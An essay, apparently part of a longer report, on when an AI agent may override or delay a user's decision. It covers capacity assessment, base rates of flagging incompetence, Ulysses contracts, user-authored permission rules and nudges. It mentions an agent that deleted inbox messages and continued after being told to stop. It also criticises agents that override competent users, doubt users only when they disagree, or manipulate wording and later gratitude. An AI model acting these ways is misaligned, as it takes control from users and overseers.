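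In the interview study *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an assessor decided that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing was not competent to choose what she ate. After a speech therapist established that certain foods carried less risk of choking than people had thought, a psychiatrist found her competent. The change of assessor may explain part of the different result, but it is strange that a discovery about food could help settle whether she was mentally able to decide.

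When a decision is riskier, an assessor can demand more evidence that the person is competent without raising the threshold for competence. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 works on the question. Of these, 22 let the threshold itself rise with risk, 12 varied only the evidence required, and seven did neither. None of the critics of risk-sensitive tests attacked the version that varies only the evidence, though at least one writer doubts that the two versions differ in practice.

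This difference seems important for an AI. If the standard of competence rises with risk, an agent that overestimates the danger of a transfer will also tend to find the user incompetent, so one mistake distorts both judgments. If only the evidence required varies with risk, the agent asks more questions, and a user who can answer them passes.

### Dax Cowart's refusals

A finding of competence protects a person only if those with power over them act on it. *On Distinguishing Justifiable from Unjustifiable Paternalism* (Kopelman, 2004) describes the case of Dax Cowart, who suffered severe burns over 67% of his body in a gas explosion. He told the hospital at once that he wanted to die, but he was hallucinating and disoriented, so the doctors could justify treating him on soft paternalist grounds.

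Months later, Cowart was lucid and articulate and still refusing the painful treatments. The burn unit's doctors told a psychiatrist, Robert White, that Cowart was irrational and depressed, and asked to have him declared incompetent so that his mother could authorise surgery on his hands. White and a second psychiatrist examined him and found him able to make his own decisions. The surgeons would not operate without his consent or a court's finding of incompetence. The burn unit's doctors kept treating him anyway, without a court hearing. Cowart eventually agreed to the surgery because he thought it was the quickest way out of the hospital.

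The doctors had expected Cowart to recover some sight and some use of his hands, but his gloomier prediction turned out to be more accurate. He later became a lawyer and campaigned for patients' rights. He said he was happy to be alive, but that the doctors should have honoured his refusal. His happiness doesn't prove that the doctors were right, because they needed evidence at the time that he couldn't decide, and the two people who looked for it found none.

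Cowart's consent to the surgery is also troubling. A user may agree with an agent just to end the conversation, and the agent would be mistaken to record this as a change of mind.

### How well do people judge competence?

The most detailed evidence comes from *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995), which tested 75 people in hospital with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease, along with 249 people in the community who were not ill. Researchers described an illness and its treatment and asked people to explain both back. They asked the patients whether they accepted that they were ill and that treatment might help. They also scored how people reasoned when choosing a treatment for an imaginary patient.

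On at least one of these tests, 52% of the schizophrenia group did badly, compared with 24% of the depression group, 12% of the heart patients and 4% of the community group. The community figure is slightly too low, because healthy people had no diagnosis and so couldn't be tested on whether they accepted it. The true rates among the psychiatric patients are probably higher, since doctors kept some of the most disturbed out of the study. Even so, nearly half of the people hospitalised with schizophrenia did adequately on every test. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a review of earlier studies, reports that more than 70% of outpatients were competent to make decisions about their treatment. Signs of a serious mental illness are therefore weak evidence that someone can't decide.

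A low score was weak evidence too. Grisso and Appelbaum chose cut-offs that few healthy people would fall below, and they warn that a low scorer is only at greater risk of being incompetent. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which covers the same patients, reports that each measure identified different people as impaired. Everyone understood more when the researchers gave the information in pieces, so some apparent incompetence came from hearing a long explanation all at once.

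Doctors fail to identify most patients who are not competent to make medical decisions. *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) drew on 43 studies of adults without severe mental illness. About 26% of patients on medical wards lacked competence, compared with 2.8% of healthy elderly people, and clinicians recognised only 42% of those who lacked it. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, a guide for doctors, adds that the 42% figure comes from eight studies, and that nobody knows whether doctors fail to notice incompetence or notice it and prefer not to say so.

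Doctors tend to ask about competence only when a patient says no. Grisso and Appelbaum cite research in which about 7% of psychiatric inpatients refused treatment, far fewer than the number whose decision-making was impaired. Most impaired patients agree to treatment, and nobody checks whether they are competent to do so. An AI could easily develop the same habit. If it questions a user's state of mind only when it disagrees with an instruction, it will overlook every confused user who goes along with its advice, and its doubts about the rest will look like a way of winning arguments.

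### What an AI can tell from text

An AI can test understanding fairly well through text by asking the user to explain the decision in their own words. It may also notice changes that a doctor meeting a patient for the first time could not, such as when a user who normally writes two tidy messages a day sends ninety between midnight and five in the morning. But it can't see an empty bottle or smell alcohol on the user's breath. Coercion, the first item on Feinberg's list, may leave no trace in a typed message if the person applying it is in the room with the user.

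Most of the signs of impaired judgment that an AI can see have innocent explanations. A user writing at four in the morning may work nights or have a new baby. Fragmented sentences may come from someone writing in a second language, and grandiose ones from a novelist trying out a character. Tone is particularly risky to rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a worry that judging people's competence by their emotions would deprive autistic people of their freedom, because their emotional responses can differ from the norm while their ability to decide is intact. Depression creates the opposite problem, since a depressed user may explain a risk perfectly but not care what happens to them.

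The percentages are small, but they represent many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*). The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts that at 560,000 of 800 million users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million, had conversations each week with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.

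These figures are less reliable than they look. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* stresses that such conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare. If a method wrongly flagged seven healthy users in every 10,000, it would report a rate of 0.07% even if nobody had psychosis or mania. The figures also count possible signs of illness or distress, so they don't show how many users can't make their own decisions.

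### What a flag is worth

Suppose an AI company builds a detector for users who lack the competence to make the decision in front of them. Of 1,000,000 users, 1,000 lack it. The detector flags 95% of the users who lack competence (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of those who have it (its specificity). Both rates are invented, and they are generous, because clinicians with the patient in the room had a sensitivity of 42%.

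| | Lacks competence | Competent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 950 of the 1,000 people it is meant to find. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 competent users, which is 9,990 people. Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or about 9%. There are so many more competent users that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

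Doctors' findings of incompetence are also more likely to be wrong where incompetence is rarer. The accuracy that Sessums and colleagues report implies that a clinician who judges a patient on a medical ward to be incompetent is right about 74% of the time. Among healthy elderly people, equally skilled judgements of incompetence would be right only about 19% of the time.

Suicide is rarer still. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, discuss an imaginary screening test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If everyone in the United States took it, only 1.3% of its positive results would be correct. Real methods are far less accurate, and AI models have not solved the problem. Using realistic accuracy figures for patients who have just left psychiatric hospital, Teismann and colleagues calculate about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year,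 and about 4,600 over a single day, because so few patients die by suicide on any given day.

### Why a flag can justify a question

The flag raises the chance that a given user lacks competence from one in a thousand to about one in eleven. It would be careless to ignore that increase, but about ten in eleven flagged users can still decide for themselves.

If the agent questions each flagged user, 9,990 competent users lose a minute each, and some feel insulted. Overriding every flagged user would take away those competent users' control of their own money to protect 950 others. It would also fail the ordinary legal standard. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a court decides whether someone lacks capacity on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it must be more likely than not. For a flag to meet that standard, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

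The agent can ask while still presuming that the user is competent. *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world*, a study of how professionals apply the Act, points to a draft code of practice that separates considering someone's capacity from assessing it. One may doubt a person's capacity and look into it while still treating them as able to decide. Soft paternalism allows the same kind of inquiry.

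The answers then work as a second test. Suppose the agent's questions correctly identify 90% of the flagged users who lack competence and clear 95% of those who have it. That leaves 855 people who lack competence and about 500 competent people still under suspicion, so the agent's doubts would now be right about 63% of the time. This is much better, but the figure is optimistic because it holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A user whose unusual way of writing triggered the flag will probably answer the questions in the same way.

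Incompetence may be much more common among people trying to move most of their savings at four in the morning than among average users. If it were one in twenty in that group, the same detector would be right 83% of the time. This is a good reason to question people who make large and irreversible transfers at strange hours. But nobody has measured the rate, and a developer who guesses it too high will think the detector is far more reliable than it is. Even if the rate is high, the agent still has a duty to help this particular user decide before concluding that they can't.

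The argument from base rates is weaker when the user has stated an intention. An agent that reads "I am going to take these pills tonight" is responding to that statement, not predicting a rare event from faint signals. Teismann and colleagues make a similar distinction between forecasting suicide and responding to what is already there. They describe a precautionary approach in which a plausible and serious threat justifies action even though nobody can quantify it, much as doctors respond to chest pain. They also found some evidence that talking helps by itself. In one early study, inviting patients to tell the story of their crisis reduced suicidal thoughts more than a standard risk assessment did.

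Even if the questions suggest that a user can't decide, it doesn't follow that the agent may decide instead. When a patient lacks competence, the decision usually passes to a relative or a guardian rather than to the doctor who made the assessment, and the patient's own wishes still count. The agent might ask the sleepless user what happens to the £20,000 if the business fails. If the user answers that it can't fail because the numbers in the date add up to the right total, the agent has good reason to hold the money for the night and suggest that the user talk to someone they trust. If the user answers that they would lose all of it, that they have £6,000 elsewhere and a job to go back to, and that they always get like this about a new idea, the agent should send the money.

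## Has the user consented, or would they?

An agent that holds back a user's £20,000 acts paternalistically only if the user has not consented to the hold. Sometimes the user has consented, by telling the agent beforehand to stop them in certain circumstances. More often, people defend the hold by arguing that the user would consent if they were calmer or better informed, or by predicting that they will be grateful later. Prior consent is the strongest of these grounds because the user actually gave it before the agent acted.

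### Tied to the mast

Odysseus ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast, then begged them to untie him when he heard the Sirens. Dworkin's 1972 essay on paternalism explains why they could follow the first order. Odysseus might claim to have changed his mind, but he had given that order to guard against a change of mind brought on by the Sirens. Ethicists call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract, after the Latin form of his name.

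Psychiatrists have the most practical experience with such contracts. Someone with bipolar disorder may know from past episodes that mania makes them refuse the treatment they need. While well, they can sign a self-binding directive instructing doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they object. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the treatment team signs it too, and that the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances they wrote it for. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008.

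*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses a UK survey in which 77% of 932 people with the disorder favoured self-binding. Most supporters who gave reasons said that illness distorted their thinking, and one wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." But 26 of the 65 opponents who gave reasons thought their judgement when ill was valid. The response rate was under 6%, so the survey may show little more than that such wishes are common among people who care about the question.

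*Binding the Self* (2023) argues that an earlier decision can bind a person later only to the extent that it expresses the values they still hold better than their later wish does. Odysseus at the mast still wanted to get home, so the crew served his own values by ignoring his orders to untie him. But if a user at 40 told an agent never to let them give money to a church, and has since converted, the agent shouldn't enforce the instruction, because it no longer expresses the user's values.

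*The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* lists safeguards for psychiatric contracts, several of which would suit an instruction to an AI:

- The person proposes the arrangement themselves, when they are well and competent.
- They have been through the problem before, so they know what they are guarding against.
- The arrangement runs for a limited time, and so does any restraint under it.
- They can revoke it whenever they like, except during the kind of episode it describes.

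The first safeguard would rule out a self-binding clause that a bank or software company slipped into its sign-up page. On the third safeguard, *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* suggests that an advance decision left unreviewed for long enough could stop being binding and count only as evidence of what the person once thought.

### Who decides that the moment has come?

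Odysseus's crew could see when they were near the Sirens' island, but the onset of mania is harder to recognise. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) describes this difficulty, drawing on interviews with 21 people who had experience of the Dutch scheme. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", but the patient admitted it was hard to tell where normal excitement stopped. Another patient's sister rang the clinic to say things were going badly. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right.

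Even when everyone agrees, the directive may take effect too late. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone involved, including the court, wanted to act at once, but authorisation did not arrive within the expected three days. In another case, ward staff learned of a patient's directive a week after admitting her. The Dutch researchers suggest that a trusted person and the treating psychiatrist should jointly ask for the directive to be activated, and that a judge should hear the patient and rule within 24 hours.

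An AI agent would have the directive available and could act on it in seconds, but it would also both decide whether the trigger had been met and enforce the restraint, with no relative or court to check it. The user can reduce this problem by choosing a trigger that needs no judgement, such as "Hold any transfer above £5,000 between 11pm and 7am". If the instruction is "Stop me when I'm being reckless", the agent must decide almost entirely for itself what counts as reckless, and it will tend to put a transfer it already dislikes in that category.

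### Revoking the contract while competent

Suppose the trigger has occurred, but the person is still competent and now wants to be let go. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* avoids this conflict by making a directive enforceable only once the person has lost competence. The directive also helps doctors judge when that has happened. A doctor might see only a cheerful, talkative patient, and learn from the directive that this is how the patient's manic episodes begin.

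The drawback is that many people write directives to get help sooner. One Dutch patient valued hers because she never became dangerous enough for doctors to admit her under the ordinary rules. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that such contracts usually take effect when the patient is most likely still competent. *Reviving Ulysses Contracts* (2003) reports that critics have called this unjustifiable "strong" paternalism. In this report's terms, it does look like hard paternalism, since someone is overruling a competent choice.

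Standing and Lawlor, in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, reply that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who passes the usual test on both occasions may still have been more competent when they signed. That is true, but by the same reasoning, a decision made after a good night's sleep would always outrank one made after a bad night's sleep. Two adults who pass the test get an equal say over their own lives even if one is more competent, and it isn't obvious why the same shouldn't hold for one person at two different times.

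When the rule is about money, the user can get around the problem by making the rule slow to cancel rather than impossible to cancel. That option is mostly unavailable on a psychiatric ward. If cancelling takes eight hours, a competent user who changes their mind always gets their way eventually. They lose only the ability to get it that night, which they asked to give up.

### Do such schemes work?

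The best figures come from a French trial of a milder scheme. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) studied 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had been in hospital against their will within the past year. They offered half of them a peer worker's help in writing a directive. A peer worker is someone who has had mental illness and is trained for the job. Over the next year, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group.

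This large difference is only weak support for Ulysses contracts. The French directives set out preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping, and did not tell doctors to overrule a refusal. Only 107 of the 196 people in the directive group wrote one, and only 29 used one in a crisis. Similar proportions of both groups went into hospital, but 17 of the 70 patients admitted from the directive group went in only voluntarily, while all 79 admitted from the control group had at least one compulsory admission. Perhaps planning with someone who had experienced mental illness made patients readier to accept help, in which case the planning mattered more than any power to compel them.

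Gambling self-exclusion is closer to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Gamblers put their own names on a list, and the operators on the scheme must then refuse them. Sweden's register covers every licensed operator in the country, yet *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* reports that 38% of self-excluded people in one survey had gambled anyway. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, explain that they typically do so on sites outside the jurisdiction. The scheme may still help. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* cites a study in which problem gambling fell after six months of self-exclusion, though it fell less among those who had tried to get round the ban. A user who also had a banking app could get round an agent's hold in the same way. That weakens the protection, but it also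 limits the damage when the rule turns out to be a mistake.

### Rules written in advance for an agent

Users of AI agents give a form of prior consent when they set permissions. They can usually specify what the agent may do freely, what it must ask about first, and what it must never do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether rules like these protect people better than deciding case by case.

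The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

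| | Approve each action | AI reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, their disadvantage remained significant against the first group but not the second. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they made most decisions later, when they tended to say yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked. None of the day's tasks required private data, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked any of them, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. All three groups felt about equally in control.

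The result is puzzling because the third group saw the same descriptions of the same actions. Part of the gap in approval rates arose because the study didn't ask participants about categories they had set to "never", which left the more permissive participants to answer. But the group let more actions through even after counting everything their "never" rules had blocked, and the study doesn't show why. It was also a simulation in which nobody could lose real money. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, though the original random sample gave a similar result.

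Users who want protection from their own later choices have to pick a rule that the agent can follow without asking them again. An instruction to ask again at the Sirens, for example, would not have protected Odysseus. Most of Yan's participants did not pick such a rule. This may have been sensible, because they had only four broad categories to choose from, and "never spend money" would have ruled out the taxi to the airport. Yan suggests letting the agent learn from the user's repeated answers and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm.

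A rule also has to be enforceable. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It deleted messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. An agent may not follow an instruction in its chat history, so the payment software itself should enforce a night-time spending limit.

### What would this user agree to?

Most users will never write such a rule. Dworkin's essay contains an argument for protecting them anyway. We all know that we are sometimes ignorant, frightened or weak-willed, so it would be prudent to take out what Dworkin calls "social insurance policies" against our worst decisions. On this argument, a protective measure is acceptable if fully rational people would agree to it in advance. Dworkin thinks they would want protection from decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, especially those people make under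 great pressure. They would not accept an absolute ban on suicide, for example, but might accept a compulsory waiting period or a required meeting with a board that had no power to stop the person.

Dworkin admits that the policy is more or less a blank cheque, since nobody has agreed to any particular measure, so he tries to limit it. Those who interfere must prove how bad the harm is and how likely, on the principle "better ten men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". It also matters how important the activity is to the person. Wearing a seat belt doesn't make driving less enjoyable, but a ban on mountaineering could take away what a climber lives for. Rational people would probably accept a policy that imposed an overnight delay before most of their savings went to a stranger, but it is hard to believe they would accept one that stopped them from ever investing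 in a friend's restaurant.

Dworkin's policy is one that a rational person in general would take out, and that person may be nothing like the user. Donald VanDeVeer, in *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986), asks instead what this particular person would accept. Roughly, interference passes his test if the person would validly consent to it, supposing they knew the relevant circumstances and nothing seriously impaired their normal ability to deliberate. They keep their own values and appetite for risk. Stopping a user from paying a fraudster easily passes, since they would want the agent to stop if they knew about the fraud. Stopping the restaurant investor fails, because they already know the odds and are thinking clearly, so their actual answer shows whether they would consent, and they say no.

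The test becomes dangerous if anyone adds more conditions. Once we ask what the investor would want if they were informed, unimpaired and also prudent with money, the answer will be whatever prudence requires, regardless of the investor's own wishes.

A more basic objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin), who pointed out that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. Nobody can make them sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that they would have agreed on Monday. Similarly, if a user would have consented to a hold but the agent never asked, the user did not consent, and what they would have said does not give the agent authority to impose the hold.

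This objection seems right about authority, but hypothetical consent is still useful. A surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger because the stranger can't say anything and would presumably want to live. The surgeon can use what a patient would choose to decide how to treat them while they can't choose, but not to justify operating on a patient who is awake and refusing. Similarly, if an agent has good grounds to think that a user can't make a decision tonight, it should consider what that user would want when deciding what to do for them. But the user's condition is what justifies stepping in, and the agent has to establish that condition separately.

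### Can a prediction stand in for consent?

An agent that has read ten years of someone's email might claim to know, without asking, what they would agree to. Bioethicists have argued for years about a similar proposal for patients who are unable to decide for themselves. Doctors usually ask the family what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 studies in which patients said what they would choose in imaginary situations and their relatives or chosen representatives tried to guess the answers. The guesses were right about 68% of the time, and were no better when the patient had picked the representative or had discussed their wishes with them.

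Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule based on opinion surveys. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if and only if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. This rule contained no information about the individual, but it did as well as the people who knew them. More recently, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) described models trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models did better than the person's partner.

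| Who or what made the prediction | The choice | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and other representatives, all 16 studies | Mostly life-sustaining treatment | 68% |
| Relatives and other representatives, easier scenarios | Life-saving treatment | 78.4% |
| The 1% rule, same easier scenarios | Life-saving treatment | 78.5% |
| Machine learning, Swiss survey | Resuscitation | up to 70.6% |

The Swiss figure isn't comparable with the two above it because the questions were different. Random guessing would get about half of these choices right, so none of the results is impressive for a decision about whether someone lives.

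Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to go further and train a language model on the individual's own writings, interviews and records. Critics have objected that people perform for an audience on social media, that the model may fall back on the most common view in its general training data, and that its predictions could never be certain. Earp and colleagues concede some of this, but repeatedly answer that relatives have the same failings. People also polish their values in front of a doctor, and relatives can't be certain what a patient wanted either. An imperfect predictor could still improve on what hospitals have now, particularly for patients with no family.

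That is a good reply when the patient is in a coma and the alternative to a prediction is a relative's guess. It fails when the user is awake, because the alternative is then the user's own answer. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* argues that in medicine, inferred preferences must not replace a patient's current account when the patient can take part. Digital traces come from past contexts, and people change. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their wishes about end-of-life care unpredictably.

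Suppose an agent's predictions of consent were right 70% of the time. Three in every ten users it overrode on this basis would have said no, and it could have identified them by messaging every user first. Better predictions would reduce these mistakes, but even with perfect predictions the agent would learn only what the user would agree to, so the problem of the painting would remain.

A prediction can, however, lead to real consent. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal that a predictor fill in a draft advance directive, which the person then corrects and approves while they still can. An agent could similarly suggest a rule before it is needed, by saying, "You've cancelled four large purchases the morning after making them. Would you like me to hold anything over £5,000 until morning?" If the user says yes, they have chosen the rule themselves, and the accuracy of the agent's guess no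 longer matters.

### Thanks after the event

The psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed in the 1970s that compulsory treatment is justified when the patient would be grateful for it after recovering, an idea now called the "thank you" test. Gerald Dworkin says parents make a similar wager that their child will one day see the point of the restrictions.

Gergel and colleagues mention a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of psychiatric patients later thought their involuntary treatment had been justified. They give no percentage, so the proportion could be a third or nearly all.

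One survey respondent, looking back on being detained, agreed that they had lacked capacity but said they had seen things very differently at the time. The same patient can give opposite answers during and after an episode, and the "thank you" test counts only the later answer.

Later approval is a flawed justification for overriding a user because, when the agent decides whether to act, it can only predict that the user will approve. That prediction is no more reliable than the agent's other predictions.

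Later approval is also weak evidence that the intervention was right, because the intervention helps produce it. A patient may say the doctors were right because she has recovered, or because agreeing seems the quickest way to get home. Earp and colleagues add that a serious illness or its treatment can change people so much that what they say afterwards may not reflect what they wanted before. Patients can also approve of the result but not the decision. Dax Cowart said he was glad to be alive but that his doctors should have let him refuse treatment.

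An AI could influence the user's later judgment of its decision even more. Suppose an agent blocks the restaurant investment and then talks to the user every day for a year. It mentions restaurants that have closed and praises the growing savings account. The user never finds out how the friend's restaurant would have done with the investment. They eventually thank the agent, but they might well have done so even if it had been wrong.

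If users thank an agent almost as often when it was wrong to stop them as when it was right, their thanks are weak evidence that it was right. Suppose, for example, that 70% of users whom an agent rightly stopped thank it later, and so do 60% of those it wrongly stopped. If half of its interventions were right, learning that a user is grateful raises the chance that theirs was right from 50% to about 54%. A developer who trained the agent to maximise thanks could bring the two rates even closer by making it more persuasive.

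Complaints are more informative than approval. If a person objects even though everything around them encourages them to approve, their objection deserves considerable weight. A company that wants to learn from its agent's overrides should have someone other than the agent ask users about them, and pay most attention to the users who are still annoyed.

### "Stop me if I try this at night"

Three months ago, a user told their agent never to let them move savings late at night, whatever they said at the time. They had twice sent large sums to online traders after midnight. The agent asked which hours and amounts the rule should cover, and they settled on transfers above £5,000 between 11pm and 7am. They also agreed that changes to the rule made during those hours would take effect at 7am, and that the rule would lapse after a year unless the user renewed it.

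It is now one in the morning, and the user wants to send £20,000. The agent holds the money and reminds them of the rule. They reply that they have changed their mind and are cancelling the rule. The user may have changed their mind, and may be perfectly competent, but the rule already covers this situation, and the cancellation doesn't take effect for six hours. The agent is following the user's earlier instruction, so it doesn't need to judge whether the transfer is wise. If the user still wants to send the money at 7am, the agent should send it, even if it thinks the trader is hopeless.

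Changing the facts weakens the case for a hold:

- The user is in Sydney, where it is midday, and the agent's clock is still on London time. The rule was about tiredness and temptation, so the agent should use local time and send the money.
- A relative is in a hospital abroad that wants a deposit before it will operate. The user didn't foresee this when they made the rule, and almost certainly would have made an exception. The agent should check that the hospital is genuine and then pay. It would have been better to agree in advance on a friend who could release the money in an emergency.
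- The user never made a rule. They once wrote, after a bad night, "God, don't let me do that again." This is a remark, and the agent should have asked the next day whether they wanted to turn it into a rule. Tonight it can remind them of what they wrote and ask whether they are sure.
- The rule has no end date, the user made it five years ago, and they now work nights. One in the morning is the middle of their working day. The agent should ask whether the rule still stands, and accept the answer.

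In the emergency, the agent lifts a restriction the user had placed on themselves, on the grounds that the user would have wanted it lifted. This is a much safer use of hypothetical consent than imposing a new restriction, because if the agent guesses wrong, the user still gets what they asked for tonight.

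## Would a warning, a default or a nudge be enough?

Most users will never tell an agent in advance when to stop them. If an agent thinks a user is about to waste £20,000, it can still try to influence the decision and leave it to them. If influence would work, a refusal is hard to justify. But mild measures need justifying too, because an agent that words every message to suit its own opinion may shape a user's life more than one that refuses a payment once a year.

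### Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria

The best-known defence of mild interference comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), they argue that people often have no settled preferences, and that defaults, wording and starting points will inevitably sway their choices. They conclude that whoever presents the options should do so in the way that makes people better off, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They call this libertarian paternalism.

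Thaler and Sunstein's main example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director could arrange the food to make customers best off, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein think the second plan is incoherent, because if people take whichever of cake or fruit is at the front, there is no fact about what they would choose on their own.

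Their book *Nudge* (2008) made nudges the main tool of this approach. A nudge leaves every option open and must be easy and cheap to avoid. The standard example is an employer that enrols its staff in a pension unless they opt out. The aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so nudgers may steer them only towards goals they already have.

An agent is in much the same position as the cafeteria director, because it has to word its question somehow. It could ask "Put £20,000 into your friend's restaurant?" or "Take £20,000 out of your savings?", and both would describe the same payment.

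In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) thinks the claim that nudges are inevitable is exaggerated. Researchers have to work hard to find differences in wording that have a large effect, and people with trading experience are less prone to one of the best-known biases, overvaluing what they already own. Many choices would come out about the same under any of several wordings. Koralus accepts that we need some defaults, since nobody can attend to every decision, but compares calling all of them "choice architecture" to calling the Amazon rainforest garden architecture. Koralus seems right. An agent has to choose some wording, but that doesn't justify choosing the one most likely to stop the payment when it could choose one that mentions both the restaurant and the savings.

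### Is a nudge paternalism at all?

Gerald Dworkin doubts that nudges count as paternalism. He defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, and nothing in the definition of a nudge requires that. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "libertarian paternalism" could be renamed "libertarian benevolence" without losing anything important.

This is plausible for a reminder that a bill is due, but less so for nudges that depend on people not noticing them. The same entry considers the view that an influence limits someone's autonomy if, on learning about it, they would reject it and it would stop working. An agent that hides the "send" button in a corner of the screen would probably limit the user's autonomy on this view, because a user who noticed would be annoyed and press the button anyway.

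### Hidden influence, bad reasoning and manipulation

Dworkin considers three objections to nudges. The first is that people often don't know they are being nudged. Smokers can see both a warning label and its purpose, but students in a cafeteria can see only where the fruit is, not why someone put it there. In one office, workers paid for more of their coffee after someone hung a painting of a pair of eyes above the coffee machine, though most of them hadn't noticed the painting or hadn't connected it with payment.

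The obvious remedy is to tell people about the nudge, and doing so may not stop it from working. George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with defaults for end-of-life care, telling people that there was a default and that someone had chosen it because defaults affect decisions. *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (Sunstein, 2014) reports that this made essentially no difference to what people did.

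Sunstein infers that people are not uncomfortable with defaults. He may be right, but it is also possible that a default still influences people who know about it. If so, disclosure protects users less than one might hope. This is only one study of one kind of decision, but it suggests that an agent would lose little by being open about its defaults, so it can't easily argue that they must be secret to be effective.

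The second objection is that many nudges exploit bad reasoning. People are more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than that 10% die. A doctor who uses the first wording for the patient's own good may lead the patient to the right decision for a poor reason. Dworkin compares this to paying children to read. The children may come to enjoy books for their own sake, but someone who does well by sticking with a default only learns to keep doing so.

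Dworkin replies that many nudges don't exploit bad reasoning, and that important benefits may outweigh the objection when the alternatives work much less well or cost much more. This reply is weaker for an AI than for a cafeteria. A cafeteria director can't discuss diet with everyone in the lunch queue, but an agent can take thirty seconds to explain to its user the risks of a transfer.

The third objection is that nudging is manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, including whether it has to be hidden or intentional. Ordinary judgements aren't much help either. Dworkin describes experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people on the left mostly supported nudges illustrated with liberal aims and opposed them when the aims were conservative, while people on the right did the opposite. Some complaints about manipulation may therefore be about the goal. Dworkin suggests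 looking at what is wrong with particular nudges instead of waiting for a theory of manipulation. A useful test is whether the agent could tell the user exactly what it was doing. It would probably be fine for the agent to say it listed the risks first because the user said they tend to skip them, but not that it made the restaurant sound hopeless because it wanted them to keep their savings.

### Is there a true preference to steer towards?

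A nudger who wants to make people better off by their own judgment needs to know what they would judge if they weren't making mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein imagine what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a perfectly rational person inside each of us, whose preferences would emerge if we removed the faulty psychology. They see no good reason to think such a person exists.

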